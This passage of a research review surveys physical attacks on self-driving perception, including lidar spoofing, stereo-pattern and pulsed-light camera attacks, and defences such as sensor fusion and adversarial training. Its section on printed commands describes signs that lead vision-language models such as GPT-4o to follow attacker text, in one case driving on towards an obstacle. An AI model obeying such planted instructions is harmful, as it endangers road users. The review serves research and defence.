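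Neither this team nor the Irvine team says which cars it fooled. Ma and colleagues hid the brands as part of responsible disclosure, the practice of withholding details that could help attackers. The Irvine team tested four models but lists five, so that readers cannot tell exactly which four it used. Withholding the names protects drivers while a manufacturer works on a fix, but buyers cannot find out whether their car is affected, and other researchers cannot check whether the fix worked.

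### When one model plans the drive

Some newer driving systems are end-to-end. They learn to plan a path from camera images without a separate detector, tracker and planner, so an attacker can target the path directly. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on such planners with NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. For a planner called DiffusionDrive, the share of plans that brought the car dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. In one recorded drive, the patches raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3%. The patches did not make any car leave the road or drive the wrong way.

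These tests are closer to the car's behaviour than a count of missed signs, but they used recorded drives, where the next image is the same whatever the planner outputs. The planners therefore had no chance to correct their errors. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the plan and the camera records the scene from its new position, so a small error can grow or disappear.

*AD²* (2026) tested attacks on end-to-end driving systems in closed loop, using the CARLA simulator, and notes that such tests are rare in research on attacks against driving. The attacker interfered with the camera's signal instead of placing an object in the scene. Altering only some of the frames made the systems drive significantly worse. A few bad frames often have no effect on a system with a conventional tracker, but this result suggests that end-to-end systems may lack that protection. The test does not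 show whether a printed sign could exploit such a weakness, because a sign's effect on the camera image changes gradually as the car approaches.

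## Do defences hold when the attack moves to another sensor or to written text?

A filter that removes printed patches does nothing about a laser aimed at the car's lidar. An attacker with several routes to the same aim will usually take the cheapest, so the cost of attacking the system is roughly

min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ),

where cᵢ is the cost of route i, including equipment, knowledge, access and the risk of discovery. If three routes cost 100, 120 and 5,000, closing the first makes the attack only 20 more expensive, and closing the third makes no difference.

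### False points in a laser scan

Researchers and manufacturers have already been through several rounds of this with lidar. A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times the reflections. The distance to whatever reflected a pulse is

d = ct / 2,

where t is the delay and c is the speed of light. A reflection that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from 30 metres away. The distances form a cloud of points, in which a detector looks for cars and people. In a spoofing attack, someone sends the lidar false pulses. If one arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar may record a point at 15 metres, whether or not anything is there.

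*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces the early attacks on lidar. In 2015, researchers sent a lidar's own pulses back to it, but the false object could not appear closer than their device. By 2017, others could predict the lidar's timing and place about ten points at closer distances. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) tried this on Baidu's Apollo software. Its detector was hard to fool with so few points, so the paper optimised their arrangement against the detector, much as patch attackers optimise colours. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) gives this attack's claimed success rate as 75%. The attack in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) could place up to 200 points and did not require knowledge of the detector.

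Two hundred points are still far fewer than the 2,000 or so that a real car close ahead produces. A detector may accept 200 anyway, because a real car returns that few when it is far away or half hidden. This suggests a plausibility check, since a car 10 metres ahead with nothing in front of it should return more points and block the laser from reaching whatever is directly behind it.

CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher assume that an attacker cannot place enough points precisely enough to imitate a real object. Sato and colleagues disproved this with a better device that placed over 6,000 points, enough to imitate a whole car at close range. But of the lidars they measured, they could do this only on the Velodyne VLP-16, an older model that most earlier research had used. Plausibility checks like these may therefore still be useful on newer lidars.

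### Random timing and pulse fingerprints

Newer lidars have features that make it practically impossible for an attacker to draw precise shapes with false points. Manufacturers added these features to keep neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, but researchers had proposed similar ideas as defences in 2017.

Timing randomisation varies the interval between a lidar's pulses, so an attacker cannot predict when the next one will leave. One unit varied the interval by 0.3 microseconds, which spreads false points over 45 metres, so a fake car loses its shape. A lidar with pulse fingerprinting appears to send two pulses per measurement, vary the gap between them, and reject reflections with the wrong gap.

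Sato and colleagues measured these effects and simulated their impact on attacks against object detectors. Random timing cut the average success rate of injecting a false car from at least 80% to between 16% and 34%, depending on the detector. Fingerprinting cut it by only 3%, but reduced the success of attacks that hide a real car by an average of 63%, compared with 35% for random timing.

The difference arises because the fingerprinted unit still accepted about 100 false points at random, which was enough for many detectors to report a car that was not there. But an attacker who can disturb only 100 of a real car's points leaves most of them intact.

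An attacker can hide a car without drawing any shape or predicting the lidar's timing. Sato and colleagues did this by flooding the lidar with pulses so that it recorded random distances. They simulated a car running Apollo that approached another car at 40 km/h. When the attack began 18 to 20 metres away, the Apollo car crashed in every run with three of the lidars, including one that randomises its timing. It never crashed with the fingerprinted lidar.

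The detector's training data can cancel out these gains. One detector design, trained on the public driving dataset nuScenes, reported the false car in 100% of cases despite random timing. Apollo's version of the same design, trained on private data, did so in 10%. The nuScenes version reports a car from as few as ten points, so real cars are harder to hide from it than from Apollo's version, but false ones are easier to inject.

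Stronger fingerprints would need more pulses per measurement, but eye safety limits the total laser power. If the lidar splits that power among N pulses, its range falls to about 1/√N of its single-pulse range, so four pulses would roughly halve it.

### Attacks on the newer units

Largely the same team found a way around fingerprinting. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe a hiding attack, presented in 2025, that uses partial knowledge of when the lidar scans each direction. They tried it on the lidar model that had prevented every simulated crash, and it hid a car 12 metres away with 98% success for 15 seconds. The simulations had tested fingerprinting only against an attack not designed to defeat it.

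The team also placed their equipment beside a private road and drove a car with a lidar towards a pedestrian standing outside the lane. They used the older flooding attack against a lidar with random timing and the new attack against one with fingerprinting. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian, with the attacks measured at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Random timing, no attack | Random timing, attack | Fingerprinting, no attack | Fingerprinting, attack |
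|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30 to 40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40 to 50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50 to 60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60 to 70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Braking from 60 km/h takes about 20 metres, not counting reaction time. The attack hid the pedestrian almost completely from the lidar with random timing until the car was about 20 metres away. It had no measurable effect on the fingerprinted lidar at 20 to 30 metres, but there the detector missed the pedestrian half the time even without an attack. A car that first detects someone at 30 metres has 10 metres, or 0.6 seconds at that speed, before it must brake, so it might still hit the pedestrian even when the attack partly fails.

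In a separate test, the team attacked a development vehicle, not a production car, running the Autoware driving software and made it crash into a mock-up of a parked car. The attacker needs a clear line of sight, the height of the lidar, and a device that can follow a moving target. The team also assumed a straight, flat road. Fingerprinting requires the attacker to know something about the scan timing as well, which has made the attack harder but has not prevented it.

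Attackers may be able to fool lidar more cheaply with mirrors than with a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) uses mirrors to redirect a lidar's pulses and create false readings. Random pulse timing and fingerprints should help little against this attack, because the returning pulses are the lidar's own.

Defenders have also tried to recover the scene after an attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that flooding leaves the finished point cloud close to random noise, with too little information to restore the scene. Its defence therefore uses the full waveform, the light signal from which the lidar calculates the points.

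### Cameras that misjudge distance

A stereo camera measures distance by comparing two pictures taken slightly apart. The closer an object is, the more its position shifts between them:

distance = fB / s,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and s is the shift in pixels. If f is 1,000 and B is 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away.

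To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both pictures. With evenly spaced stripes, it may match a stripe in one picture with the neighbouring stripe in the other. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, the software may measure a shift of 40 or 20 pixels, so the object appears to be 7.5 or 15 metres away.

Repeated visual patterns can make vehicles and robots misjudge distance. Sara Rampazzi's team found this weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida announcement *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). When the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, part of the car appeared close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. An attacker only has to put a pattern in view, and an ordinary striped fence can cause the same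 error. The team developed a check for conventional algorithms that recognises repeated patterns and prevents a wrong match, and it changed the AI models themselves. It tested its approach in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the announcement gives no success rates.

An optimised pattern can also make a car disappear from a stereo system's depth map. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tested such a pattern on five depth models. The physical test used a 1:30 scale model car, so it is weak evidence about full-sized cars.

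Other attacks alter the camera itself. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes scratched camera covers that change the estimated distance. On a commercial stereo camera, a scratched cover over just one of the two lenses was enough to change the estimate. Two methods of cleaning up the image left roughly 30% to 45% of the error in daylight. Retraining the model on scratched images did not stop an attack optimised against the retrained model.

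The Perspective-Shift Attack, from a group in Munich, also requires physical contact, because the attacker puts tape over a camera or lidar. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, points out that these sensors can be reached from outside the car and that owners rarely check them for tape. An operator who inspected the sensors before each trip would have a good chance of finding the tape.

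### Pulsed light

An attack with light leaves no physical trace on the car. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges several exposures taken in quick succession into one picture with detail in both bright and dark areas. Merging works only if the light stays about the same across the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed pulsed light at cameras so that some exposures received much more light than others. The extra light could make the merged picture darker.

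The attacker needs a line of sight to the camera and enough light, but doesn't need to touch the camera or know how it merges its exposures. The effect varied widely among the eight cameras tested. On an iPhone 16 Pro, 50.0% of frames were extremely dark. A Wyze security camera went into its low-visibility response in all ten attack trials, but never under steady light or randomly timed flashes.

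Domeke and colleagues also tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, on a stationary device. The area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23.0% of frames, and the display showed neither the planned path nor the warning that the path was blocked. They do not claim to know which part of the system caused this, and the test does not show how a moving car would behave.

Their defence compares the exposures before merging them and discards any that are inconsistent with the others. In a test with three exposures of night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The median error in brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. The test used the researchers' own image-processing software, because they could not change the software inside commercial cameras.

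This defence checks for differences between exposures, which the pulses must create for the attack to work. Making the exposures more consistent would probably weaken the attack. But if an attacker corrupted two of the three exposures, the check might discard the good one. Cameras that capture the whole range of brightness at once avoid the problem because they do not merge successive exposures.

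### Printed commands

Some experimental vehicles and drones decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) made printed signs that such models follow as if they were instructions. The attacker has to put a sign in the camera's view, know the vehicle's task and the instructions its model receives, and be able to test signs on the model in advance.

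They tested GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, whose weights are public. On the images used to design the signs, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 72.75% of the time when the task was choosing a roof for a drone to land on, 81.78% when it was driving and 92.00% when it was finding a police car from the air. The paper's text reports up to 95.5% for the last task, but the highest figure in its tables is 92.50%, for InternVL. The next table gives results on new images, and its columns without an attack show how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer anyway.

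| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL was less vulnerable, perhaps because it is worse at reading text. In driving, the attack raised its rate of wrong answers by only 18 percentage points.

Designing the attack for many views made it more reliable, as it did with patches. Landing signs designed for a single image succeeded 84% of the time on that image but only 48% on new ones.

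Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car facing an obstacle. GPT-4o gave the command to drive on in 88% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with it to the side, compared with 4% without a sign. For InternVL, the figures were 54%, 42% and 17%. In one example, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as a reason to proceed. The researchers did not test production cars. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

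Patch filters are unlikely to help because a sign with readable words doesn't have to contain any unusual pattern. Masking may not distinguish attacks from genuine signs, because covering a real stop sign can also change the model's decision.

Burbano and colleagues suggest using filters that examine images and text together, training models to resist such commands, and adapting certified patch defences, but leave all three to future work. They reject two simpler ideas for public roads. A vehicle that ignored all text would miss a road worker's handwritten sign, and one that accepted only authenticated instructions could not obey a stranger with a good reason to stop it. In their view, the system has to judge whether an instruction suits the circumstances.

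### When a second sensor helps

The usual defence against attacks on one sensor is sensor fusion, which combines several sensors. How much it helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose one attack fools the camera 60% of the time and another independently fools the lidar 30% of the time. The last row adds a third independent sensor, which an attack also fools 30% of the time.

| The car brakes if | Real object hidden | False object causes braking |
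|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an object | 18% | 72% |
| Both sensors report it | 72% | 18% |
| At least two of three sensors report it | 34% | 34% |

A rule for combining two sensors that makes real objects harder to hide also makes false objects easier to inject. Adding a third sensor improves this trade-off, but a majority vote is still slightly easier to fool than the lidar alone.

These figures assume that an attack's success against one sensor is independent of its success against the other. If every attack that fooled the lidar also fooled the camera, the 18% in the first row would rise to 30%, the same as with the lidar alone. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a physical attack on both sensors. It uses the shape of an object, which, unlike a printed pattern, affects them both.

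An attacker can also fool one sensor in a way that agrees with the other. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that fusion resisted simple lidar spoofing because the false points did not match anything in the camera image. The frustum attack places false points in the same direction as a car in the image but at a different distance. These points can seem consistent with the image because a camera shows a car's direction much better than its distance. According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, the attack defeated six lidar and fusion designs and went undetected by CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher.

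*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving perception, simulated an attack that combined infrared light with lidar spoofing. It concludes that attackers can exploit the redundancy that should make a system safe, and calls for defences designed for sensor fusion.

A second sensor helps most when the attack cannot reach it. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false lidar points to make a vehicle misjudge its position. They then developed a defence that compares the lidar's estimate with data from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's motion and are unaffected by the laser. The defence detected the attack and reduced the position error. But inertial sensors cannot detect a pedestrian ahead, so they protect only the lidar's estimate of position.

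Extra sensors also help less if a single model makes the final decision. The driving system in the CHAI tests, DriveLM, used six camera views, but its language model could still follow the text on a sign. A separate check that braked whenever a lidar measured an obstacle close ahead could have overruled the command to the robot car, and the attacker would have had to fool the lidar too. The same check would not help a drone following the wrong car, because distance measurements do not show whether a car belongs to the police.

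## Does attack research make models more robust?

Research on attacks can make a system more robust in four ways. Defenders can add published attacks to a defence's training data. They can change the training objective so that the model faces new attacks as it learns. They can test whether a defence works against stronger attacks. Researchers can also report a weakness to a manufacturer, who then changes the product. The evidence is strongest for testing and weakest for changes to products. The evidence for training is encouraging but comes almost entirely from stored and rendered images.

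### Adding attacks to the training data

Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences that learn from examples, using 56,400 of the 94,000 images in their 2025 benchmark. SAC and NAPGuard look for patches in the image, and Ad-YOLO is a YOLO detector that also learns to detect patches. For the test, they added two attacks that were not in the training images: AdvCloak, a rectangular pattern, and the pattern from Xu and colleagues' T-shirt. The table gives average precision (AP) for detecting people before and after retraining.

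| Attack | In the training images? | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | Yes | 51.8% → 71.6% | 66.6% → 72.5% | 83.6% → 86.3% |
| Repeating texture | Yes | 58.2% → 71.4% | 63.5% → 70.9% | 68.5% → 85.3% |
| AdvPatch | Yes | 56.5% → 73.3% | 65.5% → 72.1% | 78.5% → 85.1% |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | Yes | 70.0% → 76.9% | 72.9% → 78.5% | 79.0% → 85.4% |
| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | Yes | 68.5% → 76.5% | 69.3% → 76.8% | 71.4% → 85.7% |
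| AdvCloak | No | 4.2% → 71.3% | 18.3% → 22.4% | 52.2% → 73.2% |
| T-shirt pattern | No | 34.3% → 64.5% | 8.2% → 37.5% | 50.2% → 70.9% |

AP rose in all 21 cases, by a mean of 15.09 points and a median of about 8. Much of the difference between the two comes from SAC, whose AP against AdvCloak rose from 4.17% to 71.29%. Ad-YOLO, trained on the same images, rose only from 18.29% to 22.36% against the same attack, so the benefit of new training data depends heavily on the defence.

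On average, AP rose more on the two unfamiliar attacks (29 points) than on the five familiar ones (10 points), partly because the defences had been so weak against them. After retraining, AP still averaged 57% on the unfamiliar attacks, compared with 78% on the familiar ones.

The choice of training images matters too. Retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT, the small collection of photographed patches, had lowered its AP against the T-shirt pattern to 41%, but retraining it on the benchmark's images raised it to 71%. The benchmark has many more images and a wider range of patches, and either difference could explain the improvement. Both training sets existed only because other researchers had published attacks.

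All the patches in this experiment came from attacks on the detectors, and none was adapted to the retrained defences. The results therefore apply to an attacker who copies an existing method and ignores the defence. They do not show whether retraining fixed SAC's main weakness, that attackers who know about SAC can easily get past it.

Kumar and Agarwal's best classifier was nearly perfect on familiar patches, but accuracy fell when they trained classifiers on one patch and tested them on nine others. The best one then averaged 80% on one set of photographs and 77% on another. On the first set, the result ranged from 73% to 86% depending on the training patch. They warn that high accuracy on familiar patches can give "a false sense of security", because nobody can predict what future patches will look like.

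### Choosing the attack to train against

Somebody has to decide what the attacks in adversarial training may change, even though the training does not rely on a fixed collection of attacks. Early versions allowed tiny changes to every pixel. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) tested whether training against such changes also protects against attacks that someone could carry out with a printed object.

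Researchers simulated two physical attacks on stored images, using patterned eyeglass frames to fool face recognition and stickers to fool a stop-sign classifier. Against strong versions of the eyeglass attack, the best model trained on images with tiny changes was right less than 40% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary faces had also dropped by about 20 percentage points, to below 70%. Against strong sticker attacks, the best model trained this way was right less than 50% of the time.

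Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer, did better on stop signs, with slightly over 60% accuracy. Its accuracy often dropped to nearly zero against the eyeglasses.

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Training against tiny changes might be too hard for the model to learn anything useful, or the model might be learning to resist the wrong attack. The trained models did much better against the tiny changes they had seen in training, which supports the second explanation.

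Wu and colleagues trained classifiers against a rectangle that the attacker can place anywhere in the image and fill with any colours. Like this rectangle, eyeglass frames and stickers cover a small area with strong colours, though they are not single rectangles. The researchers report that this training made classifiers highly robust to the physical attacks they studied. Their simulations did not include printing or changes of viewpoint.

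The same idea is harder to apply to a detector. A classifier's image usually contains one object, so the trainer can search for the most damaging position for one rectangle. A street scene may contain a dozen people, and repeating the search for each person would take too much computation. PBCAT, the training method by Li and colleagues, avoids this search by placing each patch at random and keeping only the squares within it that have the largest gradients. The random position also prevents the detector from learning to use the patch to locate the object.

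The next table compares different kinds of training for the detector Faster R-CNN. All the attacks are adaptive.

| Attacks used in training | AP, square patch | AP, repeating texture | AP, camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Square patches | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
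| PBCAT: selected squares and faint noise | 77.6% | 63.3% | 56.4% |

Training on square patches alone did not help, even against square patches. Training on faint noise was essential, although it had seemed the wrong attack to train on in 2019. Used alone, it protected the detector against clothing textures much better than any of the ten defences Li and colleagues tested that did not use adversarial training. None of those ten kept AP above 6%. An AP of 30% or 40% is still poor, so this does not contradict the 2019 finding that such training leaves a model vulnerable.

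The PBCAT row comes from a test of the method's components. In the paper's main comparison, PBCAT's AP against the repeating texture is 60.2%. PBCAT lowered AP only slightly on ordinary photographs of pedestrians, from 96.2% to 95.4%.

Some of PBCAT's success may reflect tuning to known attacks. Li and colleagues compared different numbers of squares using the same three attacks on which they report the final results. Treating every pixel as its own square would have given a slightly higher AP against the camouflage texture (59.4%) but only 20.4% against the repeating one, so a setting that works against one kind of clothing can fail against another. PBCAT's results also depend on the detector. With DN-DETR, which has a different design, it reached 56.8% against the camouflage texture but 16.8% against the repeating one.

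Li and colleagues also ran the PBCAT detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothes from earlier attack papers. It detected the wearers in most frames, but the clothes had not been designed to evade it.

### Blurring bold patterns, training against faint ones

Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), published by Zhang and colleagues in April 2026, combines a filter with adversarial training. The filter looks for unusually strong patterns at several scales and blurs them before the image reaches the detector.

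ASD first converts the image to shades of grey, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and divides it into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. If the top two pixels in a block are a and b and the bottom two are c and d, it calculates three differences:

(b + d − a − c) / 2, (c + d − a − b) / 2 and (a + d − b − c) / 2.

They measure change from left to right, from top to bottom and along the diagonal. ASD squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root to get one number for the strength of the pattern in that block. It then calculates (a + b + c + d) / 2 for each block to make a half-size image, and repeats the process on that image to find coarser patterns, a procedure called a discrete wavelet transform.

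For a black-and-white chessboard pattern that lines up with the blocks, the calculation gives these values:

| Width of each square | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 pixels | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 pixels | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ASD's threshold | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

ASD averages each value with its neighbours and blurs any area that exceeds the threshold at any level. Unlike LGS, which smoother patterns can evade, ASD can also catch patterns made of larger blocks of colour.

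At coarser levels, the outline of a small, distant person can also look like a strong pattern. ASD therefore runs the detector four times, on the original image and on versions filtered with one, two and three levels, and merges the boxes.

An attacker who knows about the filter can use a fainter pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a detector that two of them, Xiao Li and Xiaolin Hu, had helped to train in earlier work to resist faint changes. Any pattern strong enough to fool this detector should also be strong enough for the filter to blur. The team found some evidence for this: patches and textures designed against the detector were stronger than ordinary parts of an image at all six scales they measured.

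Zhang and colleagues also prove that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the wavelet value at level i cannot exceed 2ⁱε, so small changes to the pixels produce small wavelet values. But their argument also relies on the reverse, that small wavelet values mean small changes to the pixels, and this is false. The chessboard with squares 8 pixels wide has values of zero at all three levels, although painting it on a grey shirt would change every pixel a great deal. A real pattern would rarely line up with the blocks, so the filter would detect the edges of the squares, but it could miss their interiors. It also could not distinguish two colours with the same shade of grey. Experiments would have to test whether an attacker can exploit these gaps.

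The team tried three adaptive attacks with a square patch. One followed the gradient through both the blurring and the detector. Another added a penalty for high wavelet values. The third kept all the pattern's colour values within a range of 0.17 to avoid triggering the filter.

| Adaptive attack | AP, ASD with ordinary detector | AP, ASD with trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the whole defence | 71.7% | 90.0% |
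| Penalty on wavelet values | 71.9% | 88.0% |
| Restricted colour range | 58.8% | 92.7% |

Restricting the colours was the most effective way to get past the filter when it was paired with an ordinary detector, and the least effective when it was paired with the trained one. This is what should happen if each part stops attacks that the other misses. But the team tested only one penalty weight, whereas an attacker would try many.

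Against other adaptive attacks, the combination did much better than adversarial training with an older filter. The figures are again for Faster R-CNN.

| Defence, with adversarial training | Square patch | T-shirt patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| LGS | 63.3% | 35.4% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| NAPGuard | 82.1% | 36.8% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
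| ASD | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

ASD averaged 68.7%, 21.7 points higher than the next best defence. Without the trained detector, however, its AP fell to 15.9% against the repeating texture and 4.7% against camouflage. ASD with the trained detector also did better than PBCAT against the square patch and the repeating texture, and about as well against camouflage. These results come from two separate papers, but the undefended detector scored almost the same in both.

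On clean photographs of pedestrians, AP stayed at 96%. A stricter score, which covers many types of object and requires more accurate boxes, fell from 37.4% to 34.9%. Running the detector four times raised the processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image. On YOLOv8, ASD still had the best average, but LGS protected people better against the camouflage texture.

### The perfect score on film

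Zhang and colleagues also report an AP of 100% against real adversarial clothes. They used existing videos of three actors indoors and three outdoors, with 192 frames for each of two clothing patterns.

| Defence | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| ASD alone | 85.9% | 19.0% |
| Adversarial training alone | 99.0% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

This result is almost no evidence about the new filter, because the clothes were designed against an undefended detector, and adversarial training already protected against such clothes. In the October 2025 clothes study, clothes of this kind fooled an adversarially trained detector in only about 5% of frames, compared with 77% for clothes designed against that detector.

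Zhang and colleagues chose textures with restricted designs, saying that no unrestricted clothing attack existed. But the clothes study, which Xiaolin Hu also co-wrote, had used a texture that could take any colours. Printed clothes of that kind, designed against ASD and the trained detector together, would be a much harder test than the old videos.

### What better testing has changed

ASD is a clear example of how testing can improve a defence. The attack with restricted colours exposed a weakness in the filter, and adding adversarial training raised AP under that attack from 58.8% to 92.7%. This is the proactive race that Biggio and Roli recommend. Before adaptive attacks became a normal part of testing, the filter might have been published alone. It would have looked successful, since it reached an AP of 83.8% with an ordinary detector against a patch designed without knowledge of the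 defence.

Better tests also show which defences to abandon. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, where most attacks did not take the defence into account, LGS raised the mean AP for people from 31% to 72%. When Li and colleagues designed a patch to defeat LGS, AP was 24%, compared with 37% when they attacked the undefended detector with a patch designed for it. An informed attacker could therefore do more damage with LGS in place than without it.

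Testing does not by itself make a model more robust, but it helps researchers recognise when a defence seems strong only because the attack against it was weak. That is why so much of the later work builds on adversarial training, which was a reasonable choice partly because other defences had repeatedly failed.

### From a report to a repaired product

In principle, disclosure should make products safer. A researcher reports a weakness, the manufacturer confirms it and changes the product, and someone repeats the attack to check that it no longer works. Acknowledging a report shows only that the manufacturer received it, so evidence that disclosure improved security must include a documented change to the product and preferably a repeat of the attack.

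The tests on production cars do not show whether attack research makes models more robust. Neither the Irvine team nor Ma and colleagues name the cars they fooled, so outsiders cannot link a later software update to the research.

The clearest example of product changes that made attacks harder comes from lidar, where manufacturers added random pulse timing and fingerprinting. But they did so to prevent interference between lidars, so these features are weak evidence that disclosing attacks makes products more robust.

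Researchers often develop a repair that they cannot install. Domeke and colleagues tested their check for pulsed light in their own image-processing software because they could not change the software in commercial cameras. Such work shows that a repair is possible, but the manufacturer still has to adopt it.

Publication also helps attackers, who can copy a pattern from a paper without understanding how it works. In the old clothing videos, the published designs made their wearers almost undetectable to an ordinary Faster R-CNN, while the adversarially trained version found nearly all of them. Publication therefore helps attackers most against operators who run a well-known detector and never update it. Operators who follow the research can use a more robust detector, and one was already available in this case.

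Keeping the attack secret would have left a weakness that someone else could have found, and the operator would have had less reason to change the detector. Researchers still have good reason to delay publishing details that identify a vulnerable product until its manufacturer has had time to respond. They have less reason to delay details of attacks on public research models, because defenders need them to train and test their own systems.

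### Has the field made progress?

Some of the researchers who did most to improve testing are pessimistic. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who worked on the earlier studies of adaptive attacks, co-wrote *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that progress has been slow even on the "toy" problem of tiny changes to pixels. The attacker's aim, the limit on the changes and the scoring method are all clear, yet after a decade the problem remains largely unsolved, and many tests of defences still lack rigour.

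The paper first appeared in 2025 and is mainly about language models. Rando and colleagues think these are even harder to secure because researchers cannot easily define a successful attack, limit what the attacker may do, or repeat a test on a product that keeps changing. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

Physical attacks share only some of these difficulties. It is clear what it means for a detector to miss a person, and an attacker with full access to the model can calculate gradients. But there is no agreed limit on the size or appearance of the pattern, and manufacturers can change their products without telling anyone. If researchers have struggled to defend against tiny pixel changes, there is little reason to expect quick success against patterns that cover a whole outfit.

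Rando and colleagues also say that newer language models may be harder to attack on average, but that their worst-case robustness has barely improved. There is a similar gap in person detection. Adversarial training defeats most clothes designed to fool another detector, which helps if attackers copy old designs. It does much less against clothes designed to fool the trained detector itself.

The adaptive results for PBCAT and ASD support the view that attack research makes models more robust. Against the same repeating texture, AP rose from almost zero to about 30% with ordinary adversarial training, 60% with PBCAT and 70% with ASD. The attackers knew the defence, so these gains don't merely reflect success against outdated patches. However, the two newest results come from overlapping teams at Tsinghua University who designed both the defences and the adaptive attacks on them, so the gains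 may be smaller against attacks designed by other researchers.

Rando and colleagues discuss another objection, that the field looks less successful because it has moved from artificial problems to real ones. They accept that demonstrating an attack on a poorly defined problem can be worthwhile when the possible harm is clear. For scientific understanding, they prefer narrower problems on which researchers can measure progress and build on earlier results. They also warn against making systems too opaque for outsiders to examine, because this has led to serious security breaches.

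### What would show lasting progress

The most convincing evidence that attack research makes models more robust would be a defence that keeps its accuracy under attack for several years while independent teams try to break it. Adversarial training against tiny changes to the input passed a small version of this test in 2018, when Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the figure its designers had claimed. No defence against adversarial clothing has a comparable record yet.

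Designers could make early results more informative by keeping some attacks out of the design process. Zhang and colleagues came close to doing this with ASD. They report choosing its threshold and number of levels using the square patch, and the defence then also did well against clothing textures. In a stricter version, another team would choose which attacks to hold out.

Progress should also be measured against current detectors, since some robustness may come from general improvements in vision models. RF-DETR, a newer detector, kept an AP of 72.7% against the square patch without a defence, nearly twice that of Faster R-CNN. But newer designs are not always safer, as DN-DETR, also more recent than Faster R-CNN, scored only 2.4% against this type of patch. If an old detector with a defence does no better than a new one without one, an operator may gain more by replacing the detector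 than by defending it.

A defence may also be useful if it forces attackers to use larger or more conspicuous patterns. Researchers could set a target success rate, such as hiding a person in half the frames, and record how much of the body an adaptive attacker has to cover to reach it. An increase from a small patch to a full outfit would be measurable progress, even though a determined attacker could still succeed.

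The test would be simpler for products. Testers would drive the same car past the same altered signs before and after an update, then let the attackers redesign the signs and try again. If the manufacturer published the results, other researchers could see whether the update had fixed the weakness or only blocked the pattern in the original report.
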